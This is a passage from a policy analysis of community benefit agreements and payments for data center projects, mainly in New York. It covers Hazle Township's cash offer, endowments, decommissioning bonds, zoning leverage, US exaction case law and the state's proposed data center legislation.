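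In May 2026 NorthPoint offered a $30 million fund, partly to offset short-term rises in residents' utility bills. It then replaced the fund with a $165 million package, described in The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal*. The township would get $7 million a year for 15 years, for uses such as a police force and lower trash fees. Another $15 million would go to grants for training, arts and youth programs. Once the first building received its occupancy certificate, the remaining $45 million would be split among about 4,500 households, each getting $10,000 to spend on "whatever you want".

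NorthPoint calls this a direct, "resident-first" investment, while some opponents call it bribery. *AI Data Center Developer Promises $10K Checks To Residents* (Leong, 2026) also reports a fear that anyone who took the money would give up the right to complain or sue.

The offer is badly designed as compensation because a household near the site would get the same $10,000 as one on the far side of the township. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, told The Wall Street Journal that "$10,000 doesn't match how much it's going to tank my property value". The evidence on property values does not settle whether he is right. The National Association of Realtors found that home values grew faster in counties with many data centers, but its chief economist cautioned that county figures do not show what happens to the value of a house next to one. The earlier fund for utility bills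 was closer to compensation because it was tied to a particular cost.

The case for calling the checks a benefit is stronger. If residents deserve a share of a project's value, equal payments are a simple way to deliver it. For the median Hazle household, $10,000 is two months' income. People can also judge their own needs better than a town board can. But someone who moves to Hazle a year after the payment gets the noise and traffic without the money. The township's 15 annual payments would at least reach some later residents.

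The offer still looks mostly like a payment for consent. It came after a rejection, the amount does not vary with harm, and it depends on approval. Dependence on approval is weak evidence by itself, because a developer also would not pay for a new sewer in a town that turned it down. But unlike a sewer, the checks give each household a private reason to press three supervisors to change their votes. The supervisors presumably live in the township too, so unless the eligibility rules exclude them, they would be voting on whether they receive checks themselves.

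Paying for consent can be legitimate, as when a company buys the right to run power lines across a landowner's fields. But the landowner can refuse and keep the power line out. In Hazle, a household that refuses the money still gets the data center if the supervisors approve it. The majority can therefore accept a price that does not cover the losses of the people nearest the site. Larger payments to those neighbors, with written terms preserving their right to object and sue, would answer much of this objection.

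The July outline allowed help for individual households for specific purposes, such as child care scholarships and weatherization. New York's list of uses does not include unrestricted checks to households, so a town that wanted to send them would have to argue that they were a local priority.

Public control of the money does not guarantee residents' consent either. In November 2026 the borough council in Olyphant, Pennsylvania, voted 5–2 to approve a $101 million agreement with the developer ERCOR and settle its lawsuit over a zoning permit. The borough would receive $75 million of the $101 million over 15 years. WVIA's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (2026) describes a three-hour meeting at which one resident after another asked the council not to settle. The borough's solicitor argued that if Olyphant lost in court, the developer could build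 with no restrictions.

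## Planning for upkeep and for abandonment

Four of the framework's six principles concern what happens after the two sides sign an agreement: planning for the operator's exit, covering running costs, confirming local ownership and setting timelines. Press accounts give little detail on how a town should apply these principles, but simple arithmetic shows why the state included them.

### Running costs and ownership

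Suppose a developer gives a town $20 million for a recreation center, and heating, staffing, insuring and repairing it costs 4 percent of that amount each year. The town would need $800,000 a year for as long as the center stays open, or $200 a year per household in a town of 4,000 households. The 4 percent is only an illustration. A fire station with a paid crew would probably cost more to run, and a park less.

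The town can avoid this by investing part of the money. At a 4 percent return after inflation, it needs to invest another $20 million to produce $800,000 a year indefinitely. A town that receives the $50 million benchmark for a 50 MW data center can therefore afford $25 million worth of such buildings. If the return is 3 percent, the recreation center needs an endowment of nearly $27 million. Covering only 40 years of running costs would take about $16 million at 4 percent.

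Some projects can pay for their own upkeep. Genesee County has a water shortage that has left some rural districts dry. At a July roundtable with Governor Hochul, county legislature chair Christian Yunker put the cost of the necessary improvements at $500 million to $600 million, according to Finger Lakes Public Radio's *What happens when data centers become obsolete?* (2026). The benchmark for the 500 MW data center proposed in the county would be $500 million. That would pay for most of the work, and customers' water bills could then cover the maintenance, whereas a library has no comparable income. Replacing a facility the town already runs is also safer than adding a new one, because the town has already budgeted for the existing facility's upkeep.

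The principle on ownership matters because the body that negotiates a project may not be the one that has to run it. A town might get a new school wing, but the school district would have to heat and staff it, and some of the district's taxpayers may live in other towns. A developer might also keep title to a water line it paid for, and its creditors could then claim the line if the company failed. A town can avoid most of these problems by getting each future owner to accept the project and its running costs in writing before the town signs.

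### The Uinta County endowment

In Wyoming, the developer Prometheus Hyperscale has proposed a $68.3 million package for Uinta County and the city of Evanston. According to Manchester's *Data center would provide nearly $70 million to Uinta County under agreement*, $60 million would be a one-time donation to a permanent endowment, which a local nonprofit, the Uinta County Economic Development Corporation, would invest and administer. The other $8.3 million would go to specific causes, including $5 million toward a community center in Bridger Valley, $1.5 million for a youth club and up to $1 million in matching money for public safety.

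At a 4 percent real return, the endowment would yield $2.4 million a year, enough to run three of the $20 million recreation centers described above. Unlike the $10,000 checks in Hazle Township, it would benefit people who move to the county in 2060 about as much as people who live there now. Once Prometheus has paid, the income would continue even if the data center closed. The $5 million for Bridger Valley is a capital contribution, so the community center will need other money for upkeep, which the endowment could presumably supply.

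The county faces its main risk before it is paid. The agreement takes effect only when Prometheus signs a lease with a tenant, which it has not named. This condition is reasonable for the developer, since a data center without a tenant has no income, and it does the county little harm if Prometheus waits for a tenant before building. But if construction starts first and the tenant never signs, the county could be left with an empty shell and no endowment. It would be safer for the agreement to take effect when the tenant signs or construction begins, whichever comes first.

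### Phased payments and an early exit

An agreement can tie each payment to a calendar date or to an event. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, ties its payments to events, and gets some of the money before any servers are running. According to the city's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, $2.5 million goes into each of its funds at construction financing and again within 30 days of the start of operations, with the amounts phased by building.

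Payments tied to events, such as a data center's opening, can be delayed when the events are. More than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due to come online in 2025 were late, according to figures from the research firm Sightline in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A town that has borrowed money or hired staff in expectation of an opening has to cover the shortfall itself. It can limit this risk by adding a deadline to each event, after which the developer owes the money even if the event hasn't happened.

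Early closure is a bigger risk. If a 50 MW project pays its $50 million in 20 equal yearly parts and closes after year 8, the town has received only $20 million. Losing the other $30 million does the most harm if the town has already committed it. For example, if the town borrowed $20 million over 20 years at 4 percent to build the recreation center at the start, the loan would cost about $1.5 million a year and running the building another $800,000. The developer's $2.5 million a year would cover both. When the developer's payments stopped after year 8, the town would still owe nearly $14 million and have to keep running the building.

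Towns have faced similar losses when nuclear plants closed. *After the Servers Go Dark* (Hamilton, 2026) notes that a plant sometimes supplied more than half of a municipal budget, and that schools and fire stations closed when the payments ended. Hamilton, who runs a nonprofit that advises such towns, expects data centers to close with less warning than nuclear plants do. He recommends that towns require about a year's notice, and that operators keep making tax payments at the old level for five to ten years after operations fall below a set threshold. Applying the same rule to the community investment in the 50 MW example would give the town another $12.5 million to $25 million. A bankrupt operator could not keep paying, however, so someone else would have to guarantee the payments.

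### How often projects are cancelled

Abandonment most often means that the developer never builds the project. In 2025, at least 25 U.S. data center projects were cancelled because of local opposition, up from six in 2024, according to Heatmap Pro data in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Together they would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

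Estimates of the investment lost to data center cancellations in the third quarter of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The firm Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven a year earlier, and put the loss at $64 billion (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Heatmap Pro put it at about $130 billion, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and thinks its totals are probably too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Some widely quoted numbers also include delays, so they are not counts of cancellations. The 75 projects in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the 45 for the second quarter in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) were "blocked or delayed".

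Cancellations are clearly rising, but I would not use these counts to measure the risk that a developer abandons a host community.

Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven with formal denials and four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The 11 were rejected by local governments, not abandoned by developers. Heatmap found that about half of the projects facing local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation, but that figure is little help in predicting what will happen to a project whose host has already signed an agreement. Failures caused by a lack of power, financing or tenants matter most to such a town, and these counts cover only projects that met opposition.

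If a data center is canceled late, the utility's other customers can be left paying for unused grid upgrades (Texas Public Radio, *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?*, 2026). *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts* (Hirschfeld, 2026) reports that many commenters asked New York's utility regulator to separate real projects from speculative ones by requiring deposits, signed connection agreements, minimum bills and withdrawal penalties. A town could similarly delay its own construction until the developer has signed a connection agreement and paid a deposit.

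### Half-built and empty data centers

A half-built data center would leave a town worse off than a cancelled one. The developer would have cleared the land, but the site would have no servers, and the town would not receive the payments triggered by opening. None of the coverage describes a large American data center abandoned half-built, but a very large amount of construction could stop. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which draws on satellite images, puts capacity under construction in the United States at 58 gigawatts, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating.

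The best-documented empty building is a five-story, 255,000-square-foot computing facility in Hartford, Connecticut, built in 1968. According to Texas Public Radio, Bank of America acquired it in 2004 and closed it four years later. A real estate investor proposed several new uses, including a lease to the University of Connecticut, but none went ahead. The city took over the property in 2015 and spent a decade raising money to tear it down. Demolition began in October 2026. Mayor Arunan Arulampalam called the building an "almost $10 million problem". The case shows how long an empty data center can remain a city's responsibility, although this one closed after 40 years rather than early in its life.

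Sources disagree about whether a modern data center would be as hard to reuse. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*, by Ashwin Murthy, argues that the largest ones may be harder to repurpose than their predecessors because they are so big and specialized. *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development*, from the law firm Taft, is more optimistic. It suggests that strong floors, utility connections and good road access could suit a warehouse or light industry once the servers are gone. Reuse probably depends on the site, since a building beside a highway near Buffalo has more possible uses than one surrounded by farmland. The grid connection may be worth more than the building. Murthy points out that the grid connections of former coal plants now serve solar farms, wind farms and batteries.

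For now, an operator that left would probably be easy to replace. The worldwide vacancy rate for data center capacity almost halved in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). But a 20-year agreement has to work even if demand falls so widely that many data centers close at once and nobody wants to buy them.

### Securing the payments

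The table compares ways of protecting the town in the earlier example, where a 50 MW project owes $50 million in 20 yearly installments and closes after year 8.

| Arrangement | Total the town receives | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Installments, no security | $20 million | only the installments |
| Full payment up front | $50 million | about $19 million more in present value, at 5% interest |
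| Bond or letter of credit | $50 million | yearly fees and collateral |
| Parent-company guarantee | $50 million, if the parent can pay | little, unless the project fails |
| Clause binding a buyer | up to $50 million, if a buyer takes over | a lower resale price |

The rows for a bond, a letter of credit and a guarantee assume that the agreement makes the unpaid $30 million due when the data center closes. Utilities already use similar terms. Murthy describes Ohio rules from June 2025 that require data centers of at least 25 MW to commit to the period when their load is growing plus at least eight more years, and to pay if they leave early.

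With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the town if the developer does not. A surety bond is a similar promise from an insurer. Taft warns that bonds often pay out only under narrowly defined conditions and can be hard to obtain for very long obligations, while a letter of credit ties up some of the developer's borrowing capacity. Taft does not give prices. If a bank charged 1 percent a year on the unpaid balance, the fees would total about $5.3 million over 20 years, or $3.8 million in present value at 5 percent interest. That is far less than the extra $19 million for paying everything up front, so security is probably the cheaper way for a developer to remove the town's risk, unless the bank demands a lot of collateral.

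The two sides could also settle for about $31 million at signing, the present value of 20 fully secured installments at 5 percent interest. But a developer whose capital costs 10 percent a year would value the same installments at about $21 million and would rather pay over time, which may be why developers favor installments.

An endowment pays for upkeep, so it protects against a different risk. If it comes out of the $50 million, the developer's only added cost is losing the ability to delay payment, but the town has less to spend on building. If the town asks for it on top of a $20 million building, the developer's bill doubles.

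A parent-company guarantee is useful because a developer may hold each data center in a separate company with few other assets. The parent pays nothing unless that company defaults. But a collapse in demand for AI computing could close the data center and bankrupt the parent at the same time. A guarantee from one of the largest technology companies would probably be good enough. A bank's promise would be much safer than a guarantee from a smaller developer that leases buildings to others.

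Without a clause binding buyers, a new owner of the site could argue that only the seller had promised the payments. Under such a clause, a buyer in year 8 would take on the remaining $30 million and presumably offer less for the property, but the clause has no effect if nobody buys the site.

### Paying for demolition

None of these arrangements pays to remove the building. In July, Hochul said that developers must post a "decommissioning bond". She cited the Bethlehem Steel plant on Lake Erie, which she said was still standing because the company had walked away and the community could not afford to demolish it. The September coverage mentions planning for the operator's departure but not a bond, so it is unclear whether the framework includes one.

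Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, already has such a rule. Owners must finish decommissioning within 12 months of the end of a data center's useful life and post security equal to 110 percent of the estimated cost, minus the equipment's salvage value, Texas Public Radio reports. If removal would cost $10 million and the equipment would sell for $3 million, the owner posts $8 million. The deduction is risky because lenders may take the equipment before the county can sell it, which would leave the county $2 million short. The 12-month limit could also force the demolition of a building that a new user might have taken over in the second year after closure.

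Many states require similar security for the removal of solar and wind farms, for much the same reasons. Schube and Mills (2025) explain that removing an industrial energy site can cost several million dollars, that taxpayers may have to pay if the owner cannot, and that the security should ideally be in place before construction starts. Taft notes that removal costs are harder to predict for a custom-built data center than for a solar installation, which is fairly standardized, so the amount of security is harder to set. Some states require renewable energy developers to update their estimates every two or five years. Updates are at least as necessary for data centers, since at 3 percent inflation the cost of demolition would double in about 24 years.

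The industry accepts that companies should pay to dismantle their data centers. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Texas Public Radio that the cost "should not fall on a locality". Asked who pays if the company goes bankrupt, he said it would depend on the bankruptcy, the company and its insurance. That uncertainty is a reason to get the security before construction, while the developer still needs the town's approval.

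Few localities have done so. In Linn County, Iowa, the board of supervisors voted down a decommissioning requirement that Supervisor Brandy Meisheid had proposed for its data center ordinance. Her definition of decommissioning was sensible because it would have let an owner either tear the building down or sell it to someone with a new use for it. A New York town could write its security requirement the same way and release the money once a new occupant has moved in and posted its own security.

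## What a town can require and enforce

A town's leverage to demand security, or any payment at all, depends on what the developer still needs from the town. The framework is voluntary and no New York law requires a developer to pay the benchmark, so the developer owes the money only once it agrees to pay in a signed contract.

In July, Hodgson Russ expected the final framework to include a sample partnership agreement between a developer and a host community, but the September coverage does not mention one. Few town boards can draft remedies for a breach, so a good sample might help a small town more than the recommended sum, which any town could ask for without the state's help.

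### Where bargaining power comes from

A town has the most power when its zoning does not allow a data center on the chosen site, because the developer then needs the town board to change the zoning. No landowner is entitled to a rezoning, which is a legislative decision, and New York courts rarely overturn a refusal.

New York's Town Law allows incentive zoning, in which a town board relaxes its rules on height, density or use in return for parks, affordable housing, day care or similar amenities. The board must adopt an incentive zoning system first. It can take cash when the amenity itself is impractical, but must hold the money in a trust fund for specific benefits. Incentive zoning is probably the closest thing in existing state law to a basis for the recommended fund.

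A special permit gives the town less discretion. If the zoning code allows data centers by special permit, the town has already decided that they generally suit the district, and a developer that meets the code's standards can expect approval. The town cannot refuse a permit solely because of general opposition from neighbors. Site plan review is even narrower, covering matters such as layout, access, drainage and screening. In both cases, state law limits conditions to those "directly related to and incidental to" the proposal, so a town could require a turning lane for construction trucks but almost certainly not a library.

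The State Environmental Quality Review Act gives a town some additional power. The town can make a developer study a project's effects and reduce the harm that the study finds. The review also takes time, which is expensive for a developer in a hurry, but a town that prolonged it just to get more money would risk a lawsuit.

A town that owns land or a water system can also bargain as a seller, by setting a price for a site or declining to extend its pipes beyond the area it already serves. Water may be a weaker bargaining tool than it looks, because a data center that recirculates its cooling water needs little. The agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, limits each campus to 20,000 gallons a day, about as much as 65 households use, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026).

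Tax exemptions are a good source of leverage because a developer has no right to them. An industrial development agency can refuse to grant one until the developer signs an agreement with the host community. But many of these agencies belong to counties, so the town may have to persuade a separate board to withhold the exemption. Some states forbid such conditions. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* reports that Tennessee bars local governments from requiring a community benefits agreement as a condition of state incentives or tax breaks, and that Texas bars them from requiring such agreements at all.

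A town is in the weakest position when its zoning already permits the project, perhaps because an old code allows "warehouses" or "light industry" and the developer argues that a data center qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) reviewed 42 local measures on data centers from around the country, including 23 zoning ordinances and 14 moratoriums. Nine of the ordinances defined "data center" in the local code for the first time. Several replaced automatic approval with a special permit and a public hearing.

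A New York town can often make this change even after an application arrives. In general, a developer gains a protected right to build under the old rules only once it has a valid permit and has done substantial work under it. Changing the rules early is still safer, since a court may side with a developer if the town stalled the application in bad faith.

A town cannot use any of these powers to make a developer agree. Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania, drew up 43 demands for a proposed data center, and the developer withdrew its application and filed a new one, Tom's Hardware reports.

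### The Supreme Court's tests for exactions

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars governments from taking private property for public use without paying for it. If a town seized a strip of someone's land for a path, it would owe the owner compensation. With an exaction, the town could get the same strip for free by making it a condition of a permit. The US Supreme Court has limited exactions in four main cases.

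In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The state agency agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their beach. The agency's concern was that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the beach would not help people on the road see the ocean. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the condition because it lacked an "essential nexus", meaning a link to the harm that could have justified refusing the permit.

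*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand. When the owner of a plumbing supply store in Oregon wanted to expand it and pave the parking lot, the city demanded land for a floodplain greenway and a bicycle path. Both demands were related to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger store attracts more traffic. But the city had found only that the path *could* offset some of the traffic. The Court required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the project's impact. The government does not need a precise calculation, but it must make a finding about the particular project and bears the burden of proof.

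*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money. A Florida agency had told a landowner to shrink his project or pay for work on public wetlands miles away, and it denied the permit when he refused. The Court held that the tests apply even if the landowner refuses to pay.

In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county charged a man $23,420 for traffic improvements before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The county took the amount from a published schedule, and California's courts had exempted such fees from the constitutional tests for permit conditions because a legislature had set them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the exemption. It did not decide whether a fee for a class of projects must be tailored to each project as closely as a condition imposed on a single project.

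### New York's limits on impact fees

State law is probably the bigger obstacle. In *Albany Area Builders Association v. Town of Guilderland* (1989), New York's highest court struck down a town law that charged developers a fee for road improvements. The court reasoned that the state already regulated in detail how towns raise and spend road money, so a town could not set up its own system.

The decision covered only roads, so it did not settle whether a town could charge a fee for fire stations or sewers. But New York towns have only the powers the state gives them, and it has never given them a general power to charge impact fees. The main exception is parks. A town can require a residential developer to set aside parkland or pay money instead, and in 2003 the same court upheld a park fee of $1,500 per lot in Monroe. A flat rate is therefore not automatically unlawful, but a statute authorized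 Monroe's fee, and there was a plausible link between new homes and the need for parks.

### Would the benchmark pass as a permit condition?

A town that made $1 million per megawatt a condition of approving a site plan would very likely lose in court. It would have trouble finding a state law that authorizes the charge, and a developer could argue that much of the money had nothing to do with the site plan. A local law that imposed the same charge on every data center in town would fail because of the same problem.

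The charge would also do badly under the federal tests. The nexus test depends on how the town spends the money. A sewer expansion could pass, but it is hard to see how a new athletic field would repair harm from a data center. The proportionality test would be harder to meet because the state has published no study that ties $1 million to the damage one megawatt causes. The framework's stated aim, sharing in a project's economic value, would also help the developer's lawyers because it is a different purpose from repairing harm.

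The town's best argument is that electrical demand roughly measures a data center's size, and that *Sheetz* may allow some averaging across projects. This argument might justify a much smaller fee based on a proper study, but seems unlikely to justify one whose proceeds can go to almost any public purpose.

An invented example shows how much a town might safely demand. Suppose a 100 MW data center would wear out $8 million worth of roads and require $3 million worth of fire equipment. The town also needs a $12 million sewer expansion, and the data center would use 60 percent of the new capacity. The project's share of the costs is

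$8 million + $3 million + (0.6 × $12 million) = $18.2 million,

or $182,000 per megawatt. If state law lets the town require those works, it has a good case for that sum. The other $81.8 million of the benchmark would have to come from a bargain. Some of the items on the Town of Lysander's wish list, such as making the developer pay for sewer and drainage upgrades, fall mostly on the safe side of this line.

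### Why a contract may stand differently

The exaction tests limit what a government can require in return for a permit. A developer that freely agrees to pay has not had anything taken from it. The clearest case is when the town offers something it was free to withhold, such as land it owns. The agreement can also include the developer's promise not to challenge the payment later.

A court could still treat a contract described as voluntary as an exaction if the town told a developer that met every standard in the code to sign it or lose its permit. Emails and meeting minutes would be evidence of that demand. Columbia Law School warns that a city signing a community benefits agreement must structure it carefully to avoid a takings claim, which may limit the terms available. A private agreement between a developer and a residents' coalition carries much less of this risk because no government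 is making the demand. The coalition usually has less to trade, however, because it cannot offer a permit.

The World Resources Institute recommends requiring a community benefits agreement before project approval, public funding or zoning changes. This looks sound for public funding, but requiring an agreement for approval of an ordinary site plan in New York would undermine the best legal defense of the payment, which is that the developer had a choice.

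A town could protect itself by giving the developer two options. The developer could meet the code and pay only for the harm the town has documented ($18.2 million in the example above), or pay the full $100 million and get extra height or density under an incentive zoning law. The Supreme Court said in *Koontz* that an agency complies if it offers at least one alternative that satisfies the tests. But the first option has to be a real one, and a developer that can build a profitable data center that way will probably take it.

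New York law also limits what the town can promise in return. A board cannot commit in advance to approving a rezoning, and it must finish the environmental review before it commits to a project. If it signs first, a court may annul the decision. Towns usually solve this with an agreement that takes effect only if the project wins its approvals.

### Nondisclosure agreements and annual reports

The state's advice to limit nondisclosure agreements to trade secrets and commercially sensitive information partly restates existing law. New York's Freedom of Information Law makes most town records public, and a town cannot exempt a record just by promising to keep it secret. But a broad agreement can stop officials from discussing a project at a meeting, so residents may not know there are records to request.

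In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centers have signed nondisclosure agreements, according to the World Resources Institute. The institute recommends local laws like the one in Big Rapids Township, Michigan, which forbids officials to sign blanket agreements. It suggests still allowing temporary secrecy for matters such as early land prices. That exception is reasonable because a landowner who learns that a large technology company is interested will raise the price. Water and power use should not be secret, since neighbors share the supply.

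Developers would start sending annual reports to the host community only when a data center begins operating, according to Infobae (2026). A town that wants information during construction, when traffic is heaviest, has to ask for it separately. The framework also cannot be used to punish a developer for failing to report, so the contract needs to require reporting. By contrast, Texas's governor told state regulators in September to penalize data centers that do not disclose details of their water use, CNA reports.

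Reports can also be hard to check. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that they lacked standardized figures for individual data centers, so they could not compare actual use with developers' promises. Meter readings would solve much of this problem for water and electricity. For noise and air pollution, a town would need its own tests or an independent monitor paid by the developer.

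### Who can sue, and for what

The town can sue to enforce the contract because it signed it, but its residents usually cannot. In New York, a person who did not sign a contract can enforce it only if the parties intended that person to benefit from it, and courts are cautious about finding that intent in government contracts. If a town wants neighbors to be able to enforce a noise limit, the agreement should say so explicitly. Residents could then sue even if a future town board preferred not to sue a major taxpayer.

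The right remedy depends on which promise the operator breaks. If it misses a payment, the town can sue for the money or draw on a letter of credit. If it makes too much noise, the town can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. Injunctions are slow, and a judge may hesitate to shut down a huge facility over a modest breach, so daily payments set in advance are often more useful. The World Resources Institute recommends that these payments escalate for infractions such as exceeding a water cap.

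In New York, the amount has to be a reasonable estimate, made at signing, of the harm a violation would cause, because courts won't enforce a sum meant purely as punishment. A town that wants $20,000 for each night of excessive noise should record how it reached that figure.

St. Louis projects that a planned data center will bring in $432.3 million in local taxes over 10 years. From 2029, the city will compare each year's revenue with the projection, and the developer will owe $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall. If revenue fell 30 percent below the projection in an average year, the shortfall would be about $13 million and the developer would pay about $1.9 million. This clause looks easy to defend, since the city could hardly be accused of punishing the developer by recovering only 15 percent of its loss, but the low rate also gives the city rather little protection.

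Reinvent Albany wants the state to require clawbacks, which make companies return subsidies when promised jobs and other benefits do not appear. New York's industrial development agencies must already have policies for recovering tax breaks from projects that break their terms, so an agency could list missed community payments as grounds for recovery. A clawback works only if the developer received a tax break and still has the money to repay it.

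Towns can depend less on lawsuits if they put limits on noise, lighting and building height in the zoning code or the permit, where the limits are easy to justify and a code officer can enforce them against any owner. The agreement can then cover money and other promises that the town has no power to impose. Officials who had worked with these agreements told the Federation of American Scientists that an agreement supplements a zoning ordinance and cannot fix gaps in it.

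### How the Lancaster agreement holds up

In November 2025, Lancaster signed a 20-year community benefits agreement with the developers of two data center campuses. It was probably the first such agreement for a data center, according to a Columbia Law School analysis. The table draws on that analysis and on the city's summary of the agreement.

| Subject | What the agreement fixes | What it leaves open |
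|---|---|---|
| Payments | $10 million for each of two funds | most of the choices about spending |
| Water | 20,000 gallons a day per campus | efficiency of the cooling system |
| Noise | no louder than existing background levels at certain nearby properties | a decibel figure; possibly the combined noise of both campuses |
| Clean energy | 100 percent of electricity | credits count as clean energy |
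| Air | emission controls on backup generators | how far emissions must fall |
| Hiring | a plan with percentage goals | any minimum number of local workers |
| Climate | plans for waste heat, stormwater and similar matters | which measures count as feasible |

The payments are the best-protected part of the agreement. If the owners miss one, the city can sue, charge interest or draw on a letter of credit or other security, and anyone who buys the property takes on the obligations. The city includes an early $250,000 payment for a spending plan in the $20 million total, while Columbia Law School counts it separately and gets $20.25 million.

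The water cap is also strong, because a meter reading can prove a breach. A noise limit is harder to enforce. The city will require tests before and after the sites open, and the earlier tests should supply the missing decibel figure. But if each campus has its own limit, both could comply while their combined noise exceeded that limit. Two equally loud sources together are about 3 decibels louder than one, though this matters only for homes close enough to hear both.

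The promise of clean energy is weaker than it sounds. The owners can meet it by buying renewable energy credits, certificates for clean power that someone else may have generated and used. If they fall short, their liability is limited to a $10 million letter of credit. Spread over 20 years, that is at most $500,000 a year, which a large operator might well accept in exchange for cheaper power. The letter of credit also shrinks by $2.5 million for each data center that opens in compliance, so the city seems to have less protection if a building later falls below the standard.

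The agreement leaves hiring, electronic waste, landscaping, emergency response and the handling of complaints to later plans or procedures. Some of this is sensible, since nobody can write a good emergency plan for a building without a final design. But the owners could meet a duty to produce a plan by producing a bad one. On hiring, they must set goals and make "good faith efforts", and a city that sued over disappointing results would have to prove that the efforts were insincere. A New York town could require that it approve each plan before the building opens, and set a default standard in case the two sides cannot agree.

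The owners get 30 to 60 days to fix breaches that do not involve money. After that, the city can ask a court for an order, which could go as far as halting operations completely. The city's summary mentions no fixed daily payments for ordinary breaches, so the city may have to choose between suing and doing nothing. Columbia Law School points out that small communities may lack the staff and money to take on a large company. A clause making the developer pay for monitoring, and for the town's legal costs when the town wins, would help.

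The agreement omits two things that would matter especially in New York. It does not state how many megawatts the buildings will use, so nobody could calculate a payment per megawatt from it. The owners must present a public report each April, but it covers only clean energy, while the framework's reports would also cover jobs, water and payments. The process was also not very open. A local group, Lancaster Stands Up, said it received a version of the agreement only two days before the council voted.

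### The legislature's mandatory alternative

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2026, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, would make some community benefits compulsory. Its text, published by the New York State Senate, covers new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more and expansions that add at least 20 MW. Each would have to fund three things:

1. heat pumps, heat pump water heaters, solar panels and batteries for residents of the host community;
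2. community infrastructure, which means broadband, drinking water, publicly or community-owned renewable energy, power transmission, and measures against the data center's noise and pollution;
3. whatever is necessary to "fully prevent" water pollution, water shortages and strain on sewage systems.

The list is much narrower than the framework's and leaves out schools, child care, housing and fire stations. A town would have less choice, but most of the spending would be easier to connect to the data center's effects.

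The bill does not set a price. The Public Service Commission would have 90 days to open a proceeding to decide how much equipment and infrastructure a data center must fund. It would consider residents' preferences, the data center's expected average use of power and water, and the number of utility customers in the host community. It would give priority to low- and moderate-income households. This section of the bill sets no deadline for finishing the proceeding.

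Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* calls these benefits "formula-driven and enforceable, not discretionary". They would be enforceable, but the formula does not exist yet, and the commission could consider any other factor it thought appropriate.

The total could be lower than the benchmark in a small town. If 2,000 households each received equipment worth $30,000, that would come to $60 million, while the benchmark for a 100 MW data center is $100 million. Infrastructure and water protection would add to the $60 million. Spending on water protection has no upper limit, so a developer could pay more than the benchmark where water is scarce.

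The bill would also cover some projects that the benchmark does not. Cuddy & Feder (2026), a law firm critical of the bill, says its definition includes facilities that receive electric, gas or water service from a utility. A large data center that generated all its own power from pipeline gas would have a benchmark of zero but would probably still have to fund the program. Each data center would submit independently audited financial reports every year, a stricter check than a developer's own report to a town.

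Cuddy & Feder describes the charge as an impact fee. The *Guilderland* decision would not block it, because that case limits towns and the state would be acting here. A developer could still invoke *Sheetz* if a court treated the program as a condition of a land-use permit. The state would have a better defense than a town with a flat fee, since the commission would consider the size of the data center and its community. Batteries and water protection fit that defense well, but heat pumps are harder to justify as a remedy for a data center's effects.

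The bill's section on host communities does not stop a town from also negotiating for the benchmark of $1 million per megawatt. A developer would presumably ask for credit for what it had already paid under the state program, so the town's agreement should state whether those payments count toward the negotiated amount.

On December 2, the bill was still on its way to Governor Hochul's desk, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

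The governor's deadline to act on the bill depends on when the legislature delivers it. New York's constitution has one rule for bills delivered during a session and another for those delivered after final adjournment, which may explain why two law firms describe different deadlines. Greenberg Traurig says she has 10 days after delivery. Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026) says that if delivery comes after the legislature adjourns, she has 30 days and an unsigned bill dies. Under that rule, a very late delivery could push the decision into January.

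Gov. Hochul's recent record on AI bills is mixed. In November she vetoed the bill on accuracy warnings, calling it an inflexible "one-size-fits-all approach", and then signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). She could also sign the data center bill on condition that the legislature amends it later, so the host community program could become law in a different form. The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, said during the debate that she expected amendments.

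The legislature might have the votes to override a veto. Best Law Firms reports that the bill passed 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, and an override takes 42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly. But legislators would have to return before their terms end on December 31, which would leave them almost no time if the veto came in the last days of the year. Some also might not vote against a governor of their own party.

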